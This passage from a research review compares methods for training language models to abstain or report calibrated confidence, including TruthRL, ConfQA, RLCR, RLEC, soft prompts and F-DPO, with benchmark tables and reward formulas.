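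A better test of judgement is to compare each trained model with a baseline that randomly withholds the prompted model's answers until it answers as few questions as the trained model.

| Model and method | Questions answered | Correct | Correct after random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 53.4% | 19.9% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 51.5% | 31.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 21.1% | 9.8% | 5.7% |
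| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 31.5% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

By this measure, R-Tuning only made Llama abstain more often. TruthRL kept far more correct answers on both models than random abstention would have. Some of that advantage could come from better recall rather than better judgement about when to abstain, since training with the two-valued reward raised Llama's correct answers to 36.7%.

R-Tuning may do badly here partly because of how Wei and colleagues labelled the questions. They trained the model to refuse a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, whereas Zhang, Diao and colleagues checked one answer per question and trained the model to refuse if it was wrong. Under Wei and colleagues' stricter rule, the model is trained to answer many questions it usually gets wrong, so this version of R-Tuning still teaches some guessing.

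TruthRL's benefits are clearer with retrieved documents. Llama's correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% on average, and its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. Llama's net score was 37.2 on CRAG, 28.8 on NQ and 37.4 on HotpotQA. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, while its correct answers fell by only one point. Both models still scored just below zero on MuSiQue.

Another result points to real improvement. Some CRAG questions name the possible answers, such as which of two things is larger, so a model can easily guess. On these questions, TruthRL raised correct answers from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. The percentages imply that there were only about 100 such questions, all from the same source as the training data.

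The models were told in the test prompt to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, so it is unclear how much of this behavior would transfer to new tasks without that instruction.

### The arithmetic test

All four question sets contain many questions that these models can't answer, so it is a good policy to abstain often on any of them. But the prompted model already solves most of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so a model that has merely learned to refuse should do very badly on it. Wei and colleagues tested five methods on GSM8K, none of which used arithmetic problems in training.

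| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% | 66.7 |
| SFT | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% | −67.4 |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% | 59.8 |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% | −4.0 |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 71.9 |

On GSM8K, R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of the problems, though the prompted model solved most of them. TruthRL abstained on 2.7%, so it had not learned to refuse questions just because they looked unlike its training questions. It solved only about 21 more of the 1,319 test problems, which could be noise. It also gave about 47 fewer wrong answers, which is more convincing.

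Refusals don't fully explain R-Tuning's collapse, because plain SFT lost 67 points of accuracy with no refusals in its training data. Both methods train on short answers without reasoning, which probably taught the model to skip the intermediate steps that arithmetic needs. The third method kept nearly all its accuracy. It trains on reasoning that the model wrote itself, including traces that end in "I don't know" for unknown questions. If R-Tuning's model could no longer work through a problem, refusing was often more honest than answering, although the training had caused that inability.

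Another explanation follows from Kang and colleagues' account, in which a model gives its default response to anything unfamiliar. R-Tuning makes that default a refusal, so a model fine-tuned on factual questions would refuse arithmetic problems because they are unfamiliar. Adding written reasoning to every R-Tuning target, while keeping the number of refusals the same, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

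### When training ends in silence

TruthRL's reward can also push a model into abstaining on every question. If the model's answers score below zero on average, it can raise its reward to zero by always abstaining. *KARL* reports that a fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 can cause this early in training. Once every sampled response to a question is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and the model can't learn to answer again.

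One might expect the penalty for drifting from the original model to prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. In their simplified model, a number v determines the probability σ(v) of answering instead of abstaining. Training changes v in proportion to

$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

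Here q is the chance that the answer is right, λ is the penalty for a wrong answer, v₀ is the value of v before training, and β is the strength of the pull back towards the original model. The factor σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) multiplies both the reward and the pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Training therefore gives a model that has nearly stopped answering almost no push to start again, even on questions it would get right.

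Training on difficult questions also lowers v for easy ones, because all questions share the model's weights. If each question had its own v, the training would do little harm, since the model would stop answering only the difficult questions.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and difficult trivia and tracked 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with the 7B model, the probability fell just as fast, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

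During such a collapse, the average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement. Developers would also need to track correct answers.

Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues' training data, especially with retrieval, may have made the average reward for answering positive. That fits the runs with retrieval, where both prompted models scored above zero on CRAG. It fits Qwen without retrieval less well, since the prompted model scored −17.4 on CRAG, yet after training it still answered a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. Another important difference is that Che and colleagues' model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, while TruthRL lets the model reason first, which may give it more to base the choice on.

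One of Wei and colleagues' experiments does look like a collapse into abstaining. When they replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple matching rule, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and hardly any correctly, and abstained on the rest. Such a rule probably rejects many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so that abstaining earns more reward on average than answering.

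GRPO can cancel the effect of a larger penalty meant to make a model more cautious. Suppose 15 of 16 sampled answers are abstentions and one is wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the effective penalty is always 1, and training pushes the model toward a 50% confidence threshold for answering, whatever penalty the developer sets.

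### Training a confidence figure instead

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, which leaves the decision to a software cutoff like the one tested with GPT-5 mini. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to report confidence in this way, with a method called RLCR. Its reward is

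$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

where q is now the confidence that the model states. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

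Replacing the squared term, known as the Brier score, with a logarithmic score can make a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earn a higher reward than an honest attempt. In a toy prediction task, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave such answers almost every time and got nothing right, while one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. On real questions, training with the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse. Che and colleagues would still give correctness more weight than RLCR does, because p² is nearly flat when p is close to zero, which gives little incentive to improve on the hardest questions.

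Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with supporting passages, and removed some of the passages to create uncertainty. They then tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

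| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New sets, accuracy | New sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a prompt to analyse doubts | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

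Rewarding correctness alone improved calibration on HotpotQA but made it worse on the new datasets. RLCR improved calibration on both, and the reward mattered more than the prompt. Even without the instruction to analyse its uncertainty, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.26 on the new datasets. The transfer ratio for the reduction in calibration error is 0.38 against the untrained model and 0.74 against the model rewarded only for correctness. The second ratio is higher partly because the correctness-only model's calibration got worse on the new datasets.

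An error of 0.21 is still seven times the error on HotpotQA, and the model was mostly overconfident. Software that accepted every answer with at least 75% confidence would let through many that are much less likely than that to be right. The ranking of answers by confidence changed little. A correct answer had a 69% chance of getting higher confidence than a wrong one on HotpotQA, and a 68% chance on the new sets. Guessing would give 50%. A developer with some labelled questions from the new task could therefore correct the confidence scale, as Moon did with self-checks, but the ranking would remain fairly weak.

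*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) shows, in a harsher test, that the ranking can also get worse when the task changes. Its baseline was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on trivia and search questions with only a Brier reward. When this model moved to GSM8K, its calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.33, and the ranking measure fell from 83% to 67%. That is about the level in Damani and colleagues' tests, which suggests that their ranking held steady partly because it was never strong on HotpotQA.

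Supervised warm-up again hurt performance outside the training task. Damani and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, and fine-tuning it first on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty lowered calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18. But it also lowered accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. Having the model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a cutoff largely meets this objection, and a hospital can set a higher cutoff than a quiz app without retraining the model. TruthRL's advantage is that it needs neither extra software nor a confidence scale that holds across tasks.

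### Questions that nobody could answer

So far, "I don't know" has meant that the model lacks a fact that somebody else knows. But users also ask questions that can't be answered as worded. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight, even an expert couldn't calculate the dose.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some leave out necessary details or don't make clear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern recent events or have no known answer. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains, including by asking for clarification or pointing out the problem. Recall alone would favour a model that always refuses, but the datasets also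 include answerable questions, and models rarely abstained on those.

Models scored almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions and close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring about the same on average at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The closed models tested were GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

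The comparison of training methods is likely to stay relevant for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training usually helps most. In one test, they deleted everything before the final question in GSM8K problems. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and answered anyway. Letting one of them think for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or fell.

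The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a copy after each stage of training, which lets us see where abstention got worse. SFT and preference training mostly improved abstention, though SFT sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers then lowered it overall, as we would expect from Wei and colleagues' two-answer example, because such a reward gives no credit for abstaining.

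This comparison included neither R-Tuning nor TruthRL. TruthRL's success on GSM8K shows that it doesn't refuse problems it can solve, but leaves open whether it refuses problems with missing numbers. Testing it on a mix of the intact and shortened problems would measure both behaviors.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often where they should, with little increase in unnecessary refusals. The researchers doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty,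 but it may make a model more likely to abstain when its reasoning already shows doubt.

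## What happens when prompting and training are combined?

Fine-tuning raises the probability of a target answer given everything in the prompt, so if the same instruction comes before every training question, the model can learn to show its new behaviour only when that instruction is present. UALIGN and FAITH combine prompting and training by putting uncertainty estimates in a trained model's prompt, and Gong and colleagues used worked examples to repair fine-tuned models. Experiments with a method called ConfQA show more clearly how prompting and training interact, because they tested an instruction and the training separately and together.

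### How ConfQA makes its training labels

In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 3,000 questions from DBpedia, a knowledge graph, which stores single facts such as that a railway company is located in India. The model answered each question, and the larger Llama-3.1-405B compared its answer with DBpedia's. The training target was DBpedia's answer if the model was right and "I am unsure about the answer" if it was wrong.

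This is close to the refusal version of R-Tuning. During both training and testing, ConfQA's system prompt includes an instruction that the researchers call a dampener. It reads "Answer only if you are confident" and tells the model to reply with the "unsure" sentence otherwise.

Simple facts make the labels easier to interpret. A model that answers a DBpedia question incorrectly has usually failed to recall one fact, whereas a wrong answer on MMLU may come from faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues also expected caution about single facts to carry over to longer statements built from them. They generated the questions with a script from *Head-to-Tail* (2023), a benchmark that sorts people and things by popularity. They took 1,000 questions from each of three groups (popular, less popular and obscure).

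Two controls support these choices. When the researchers trained on 3,000 MMLU questions instead, the model answered only about 7% of CRAG questions under the instruction, versus 44% after training on DBpedia. When they kept the true answer as the target for every DBpedia question, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 68%, from 35% for the untrained model under the same instruction. The second result fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on unknown facts encourages hallucination.

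### The instruction alone, the training alone, and both

The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions. The last column averages the net truthfulness score over the three sets that did not supply training data.

| Training | Instruction at test | DBpedia | IMDb | SimpleQA | CRAG | Net score, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 52.0 / 26.0 | 44.8 / 21.0 | 20.0 / 35.9 | 58.7 / 25.7 | 13.7 |
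| None | Yes | 47.0 / 26.2 | 40.7 / 23.2 | 16.8 / 35.2 | 57.5 / 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Without the instruction | No | 42.0 / 23.3 | 40.2 / 21.8 | 12.0 / 21.6 | 52.6 / 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Without the instruction | Yes | 36.0 / 13.8 | 34.2 / 15.2 | 5.8 / 6.7 | 46.0 / 9.8 | 18.1 |
| With the instruction | No | 49.0 / 17.5 | 43.0 / 16.0 | 17.3 / 26.8 | 57.0 / 23.4 | 17.0 |
| With the instruction | Yes | 31.5 / 5.2 | 32.5 / 4.2 | 4.9 / 2.1 | 39.4 / 4.4 | 22.0 |

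On the three new sets, adding the instruction cut wrong answers by an average of 1.3 points in the untrained model and 18.5 points in the model trained with it. The last two rows use the same weights, so the instruction caused the whole difference between them, but it had this effect only because of the training.

Adding the instruction at test time reduced errors even in the model trained without it, from 19.9% to 10.6% wrong answers on the new sets. Training had already made the "unsure" sentence more likely, so a prompt containing that sentence could lead the model to abstain more often. Using the instruction in both training and testing brought wrong answers down to 3.6%. Training with the instruction also made abstention easier to switch off. Without the instruction at test time, the model trained with it gave 39 correct answers per 100 new questions, close to the untrained model's 41,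 while the model trained without the instruction gave 35.

ConfQA's low error rate came with far fewer correct answers. On SimpleQA, it answered only 7% of the questions, and its correct answers fell by three-quarters. It gained 18.6 points over the untrained model, but a model that refused every question would have gained 15.8. On CRAG, the instruction alone had a better net score than ConfQA (37.2 against 35.0), though ConfQA would be far ahead if the score deducted 3 points for each wrong answer.

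ConfQA did learn something about which questions to decline. It got 4.9% right on SimpleQA, 39.4% on CRAG and 32.5% on IMDb. The untrained model would get 2.5%, 30.5% and 25.0% if it withheld answers at random, the same baseline applied to TruthRL. The IMDb result is the weakest evidence of transfer because its questions were generated by the same script as the training questions, with only the subject changed to film.

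It is unclear how far the model's response depends on the exact wording, because the instruction contains the target sentence word for word and Huang and colleagues did not test a paraphrase. In the tests without the instruction, they also removed the rest of the system prompt, including a request for short answers without reasoning. Since Le Jeune and colleagues found that brevity prompts can make models less factual, that request may have hidden some benefit of the instruction for the untrained model. *Head-to-Tail* reports that asking for "unsure" significantly reduced hallucination, but its prompt also included two worked examples, one of which ended in "unsure".

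### Longer answers and searches

For long answers, Huang and colleagues left out the instruction and asked for as many specific details as possible. Training raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 67.0% on LongFact and from 35.4% to 42.0% on biographies, while the share stayed level on a third set. The trained model declined to write 12.6% of the biographies. If the average excludes those, and the untrained model got nothing right on them, the exclusion would explain about 5 of the 6.6 points gained.

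Training hardly changed multiple-choice scores, which went from 82.7% to 82.8% on MMLU and from 66.3% to 65.4% on a harder version. These tests were also run without the instruction, so they show that the model keeps its general knowledge when a developer leaves the instruction out, but they don't measure how the instruction affects reasoning tasks.

A system can also use search when the model abstains. The full system, ConfRAG, starts the model and a search pipeline together, and stops the search if the model gives an answer. On CRAG, it answered 62.3% of questions correctly and 23.5% incorrectly, almost the same as always searching (61.1% and 23.8%), and cut the median wait from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. But the hallucination rate rises back above 5%, because the search pipeline answers most of the questions on which the model abstained and gets many of them wrong.

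### Training a model to follow a threshold

ConfQA's instruction is either on or off. A stated confidence threshold would give finer control, but Moon found that untrained models hardly respond to one. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) used a method called RLEC to train models to respond to the threshold. Each training prompt contains a target p, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p/(1 − p).

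An earlier method used the same rewards with GRPO, and its model behaved the same at every target. According to He and colleagues, this happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the penalty. RLEC subtracts the mean but skips the division. In the earlier example of 15 abstentions and one wrong answer, RLEC gives the wrong answer an advantage of −0.94 at a target of 50% and −8.44 at 90%, while GRPO gives it −3.87 at both.

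Such large values can make training unstable, so RLEC also multiplies all three rewards by

$$(1-p)^b$$

where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. The factor shrinks the rewards at high targets without changing when answering pays, because it scales every outcome at a given target equally.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. Raising the target from 10% to 90% increased average abstention across eight test sets from about 19% to 49%, and average accuracy on the questions answered from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a plain correctness reward, a fixed penalty or the earlier method barely changed their behavior in response to the same prompts. When He and colleagues restored the division and kept everything else, the model nearly stopped responding to the target. The model learns to follow the instruction during training,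 and the prompt only sets the level. By contrast, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) fixes the penalty, and therefore the threshold, during training.

The way the model adjusted to the target carried over to new subjects better than its accuracy did. Accuracy fell short of the target by 1 point on average on HotpotQA, but by 38 points on SimpleQA Verified, hardly better than the 39 points for training with a plain correctness reward. On that benchmark, the model abstained more than the baseline did, but it would have scored higher by never answering. Training on mathematics and HotpotQA evidently did not teach the model to estimate its accuracy on obscure facts.

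### Prompts made of learned vectors

A language model turns each word or word piece of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt adds extra vectors. Training adjusts only the added vectors and leaves the model's weights frozen. People can't read the learned prompt because its vectors need not match any word.

Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, trained soft prompts against hallucination with a method called RCSP. One part of its loss uses questions that come with a true answer f and a false answer h:

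$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = (1-\mu)\,\text{CE}(a) + \mu\,\text{CE}(f) - \lambda\,\text{CE}(h) + \beta\,\text{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

CE is the average negative log-probability per word piece, and a is an abstention such as "I don't know". The minus sign means the loss falls as the false answer h becomes less probable. If λ is 1 and training halves the probability of every word piece in h, this term lowers the loss by 0.69. The last term keeps the model's outputs close to those it gives without the soft prompt. The weight μ starts at 0.4 and rises, so the emphasis of training shifts from abstaining to answering. A second loss uses ordinary questions with true answers to preserve the model's ability to answer.

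Unlike ConfQA, RCSP doesn't check which questions the model can answer correctly. Every question in the contrast set has both an abstention and a true answer as targets, so the loss provides little signal about when to abstain. For Llama, μ reaches 1, which removes the abstention target from the last part of training.

For Gemma 3 12B, RCSP trains 1.16 million parameters, about 0.009% of the model's total. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model, would train 148 million in the version the researchers cite, and full fine-tuning would train all 12.3 billion. RCSP's count is consistent with 40 vectors of 3,840 numbers each, plus a small network that generates them during training.

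The training data came from HaluEval, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers. The last three test sets are out-of-domain. The written prompt is "Reply 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer".

| Test set | Gemma, plain | Gemma, written | Gemma, soft | Llama 3.1 8B, plain | Llama, written | Llama, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 38.0 / 58.0 | 36.0 / 54.7 | 39.0 / 55.0 | 34.0 / 59.7 | 35.7 / 60.0 | 38.0 / 60.7 |
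| TruthfulQA | 30.9 / 67.7 | 23.0 / 69.6 | 31.3 / 65.9 | 22.1 / 76.5 | 20.7 / 73.3 | 24.9 / 71.4 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 / 40.0 | 54.0 / 39.7 | 56.0 / 37.3 | 45.0 / 52.0 | 45.7 / 48.0 | 51.7 / 41.3 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 29.0 / 62.0 | 26.7 / 66.7 | 29.7 / 57.7 | 22.0 / 67.3 | 15.3 / 47.3 | 19.0 / 64.3 |
| SimpleQA | 9.0 / 87.2 | 8.3 / 85.0 | 10.3 / 86.3 | 6.7 / 90.7 | 5.7 / 91.0 | 7.3 / 92.0 |

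On Gemma, the soft prompt raised the net score by an average of about 3 points on the two datasets related to its training data and nearly 4 points on the three new ones, so the small gain carried over fully. On Llama, the only clear gain on the new datasets was 17 points on WebQuestions. A written prompt telling the model to make a plan and follow it did almost as well there, with 50.3% correct and 40.7% wrong. On MedHallu, the soft prompt left Llama's net score unchanged, while the "I don't know" prompt raised it by 13 points.

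Siddiqui and colleagues report that the soft prompt beat every written prompt in nine of the ten comparisons. Their measure, the F-score, is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + a}$$

where c, i and a now stand for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Answering one more question raises F if the chance of being right is above F/2. At an F-score of 10%, typical of SimpleQA here, any guess with more than a 5% chance of being right improves the score. By the net truthfulness score, the soft prompt comes first in six of the ten comparisons.

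Some of these leads amount to only a few answers. On the 217 TruthfulQA questions, the soft prompt gave Gemma one more correct answer and four fewer wrong ones than no prompt. The paper reports 500 questions for each of the other sets, but most of the percentages are consistent with samples of 300. The written prompts may also be a weak baseline, because the researchers used base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared RCSP with LoRA and R-Tuning only by the number of trained parameters, so the results don't show whether RCSP reduces hallucination as well as those methods do.

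### The same data in the prompt or in the weights

In an older paper, *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) directly compared training a soft prompt attached to the system message with training the whole model. Both were trained on one artificial task, in which the model had to pick out names beginning with a certain letter from a list, and any name not on the list counted as a hallucination. They then tested both on answering questions from web passages, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports from conversations. To limit side effects, they also trained on other prompts where the model had to keep its original outputs. The table shows how often GPT-4 found unsupported content, averaged over the three real tasks.

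| Model | Untrained | Soft prompt | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca 13B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.9% | 33.4% | 33.7% |

Full fine-tuning worked better than the soft prompt on the artificial task, but with Orca it worked worse when the task changed. Jones and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning picks up more accidental features of the training task. For instance, correct answers to the names task contain no line breaks, so a model may learn to avoid them and stop abruptly after writing "The items are:". In clinical reports, the soft prompt cut terms missing from the conversation by 19% and terms found in it by only 1%, so it did not simply make Orca say less.

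The two methods performed almost equally well on Vicuna, and the researchers tuned their training settings only on Orca. Most of Orca's improvement came from the clinical reports. The prompts contain all the information needed for the tasks, so the results show whether a model misreads a source, not whether it recalls facts. This is still the best evidence here that a learned prompt can generalise better than the same training applied to the weights.

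### What each arrangement costs

| Arrangement | Training data | Training effort | Access needed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | None, but testing wordings takes labelled questions | None | Any model, including one behind an API | Delete the text |
| Soft prompt (RCSP) | 35,600 questions with answers, 8,600 of them also with a false answer | 1.16 million numbers for Gemma, three passes through the data | Open weights | Remove the vectors |
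| Fine-tuning with an instruction (ConfQA) | 3,000 questions with answers | About 100 steps on 32 H100 GPUs for the 70B model | Weights | Drop the instruction, or restore the old weights |
| Reinforcement learning with a threshold (RLEC) | 30,000 questions with checkable answers | Five passes, with several sampled answers per question | Weights | Set the target to 0, or restore the old weights |

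Soft prompts save less than their small number of trained parameters suggests. Training still runs the whole frozen model forwards and backwards to work out how each vector should change, so the savings are mainly in memory and storage. The soft prompt also needed about twelve times as many labelled questions as ConfQA, though most came from existing datasets. ConfQA's labels need no human marking, but a developer has to remake them for each model.

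Soft prompts are the easiest trained method to reverse. The same model can use a cautious soft prompt for medical questions and none for casual ones, and removing the soft prompt restores the original model exactly. Dropping ConfQA's instruction restores most of the lost answers, but the trained model still answered only 44% of SimpleQA questions without the instruction, compared with 56% before training.

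## Do the gains hold in other model families?

Even if a developer remakes ConfQA's labels for a new model, the method may not work on that model. The claim that a method "generalises across models" can mean that it works when researchers rerun it from scratch on another family, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, that training data made with one model improves another, or that a prompt written for one model helps another. Most of the evidence is about rerunning the method.

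### One preference method on seven models

People who rate answers often prefer a confident answer to a true one. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, a rater may choose a polished answer naming Sydney over one that just says "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then train the model towards the false answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) correct for this with a method called F-DPO. They took pairs of answers from a public preference dataset, had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated, and had a language model write false versions of correct answers.

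Label flipping swaps the two answers if the preferred one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer. If both answers have the same label, the original preference stands. F-DPO then adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\Delta)\big), \qquad m = \log r_w - \log r_l$$

As before, r_w and r_l are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the better and the worse answer. Δ is 1 if only the better answer is factual. Otherwise Δ is 0, and F-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. The researchers set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, ordinary DPO pushes the two answers apart with less than 1% of its maximum force by the time m reaches 50. When Δ is 1, F-DPO still pushes with more than 99% of its maximum force at that point, and its force falls to half only when m reaches 100.

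All seven models trained on the same 45,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, first on held-out prompts from the same data and then on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, untrained | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
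| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models, while ordinary DPO made five of them worse than before training. Compared with the untrained models, F-DPO cut the hallucination rate by 55% to 89% on Qwen and by 31% to 40% on Llama. The 9B Gemma model barely changed and the 2B one got slightly worse, although the abstract reports consistent improvement over the untrained models. If the test used 500 prompts, as the percentages suggest, the 9B model gave two fewer bad answers and the 2B model gave nine more, which could be noise. Qwen2.5-14B started at the same 7.2% as Gemma-2-9B and fell to 0.8%, so a low starting rate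 doesn't explain Gemma's result.

The best version of the method also varied across models. On Gemma-2-9B, label flipping without the margin gave 6.4%, slightly better than the full method. Leaving out pairs in which both answers were hallucinated improved results for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B but worsened them for the other three models tested.

The largest fall, from 42.4% to 8.4% on Qwen3-8B, should be read with caution. The untrained model's hallucination rate on AlpacaEval was only 1.7%, and GPT-4o-mini rated 49% of its answers to the held-out prompts as unhelpful, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. The held-out prompts seem to have caused some other problem for the model, and training may have fixed that rather than improved its factual knowledge. The judge's factuality score also covers more than accuracy. In one printed example, an answer that complied with a request to break a government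 agency's encryption scored 1 for factuality, while a refusal scored 9. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by refusing harmful requests. Human ratings of a sample agreed fairly well with the judge's (a correlation of 0.8), but the same judge had labelled the training data.

On AlpacaEval, the average rate fell only from 3.5% to 3.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose. The average was already low, so this test can't show whether the large gains carry over.

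### What a multiple-choice score can show

Chaduvula and colleagues used TruthfulQA as a more distant test, but only with Qwen2.5-14B, so the result gives no evidence about other families. Their method raised the MC1 score from 0.500 to 0.585, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.472. MC1 doesn't require the model to write an answer. It counts a question as correct if the model gives the one true answer on a list a higher probability than any of the false ones.

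A model could pass an MC1 question by giving the true answer a probability of 0.2% and each false one 0.1%, yet almost always write something else. MC1 also measures what F-DPO trains models to increase, the probability of true answers relative to false ones.

The model's own written answers did not show the same gain. Their word overlap with true reference answers fell slightly, from 0.315 to 0.306 on one measure. Overlap is a poor test of truth, because "Sydney is the capital" and "Sydney is not the capital" share nearly all their words. Fine-tuning on factual answers had the opposite effect, with the highest overlap (0.383) and an MC1 score of only 0.393. To find out whether F-DPO makes free answers more truthful, someone would have to mark those answers. (The paper also prints identical figures for MC1 and another multiple-choice measure in every row, so one of those columns may be a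 copying error.)

### Which family gains least depends on the method

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained eight models from the same three families with VeriFY, a method that teaches a model to check its answer before replying. The model answers a question, writes and answers a related one, then answers the original again. It abstains if its two answers to the original question disagree. The training examples show all these steps, but the loss skips any step that contains a false answer, much as Mask-DPO skips sentences.

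On TriviaQA, VeriFY raised the net truthfulness score by 10 to 24 points on the four Gemma models, by 16 and 21 points on the two Qwen models, and by 8 points on Llama-3.2-3B, but the score fell by 0.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama gained least from VeriFY, whereas Gemma gained least from F-DPO. Both Llama models already made fewer errors and abstained more often than models of similar size, so VeriFY had less to correct. No family seems to respond poorly to factuality training in general, but a method that works well on one family may not work as well on another.

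In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training answers to remove claims that the model couldn't recall. They asked the model five questions about each claim and kept the claim if at least two answers supported it and at most two contradicted it. They built separate training data for Qwen3-4B and OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and compared the results with ordinary SFT on 500 biographies.

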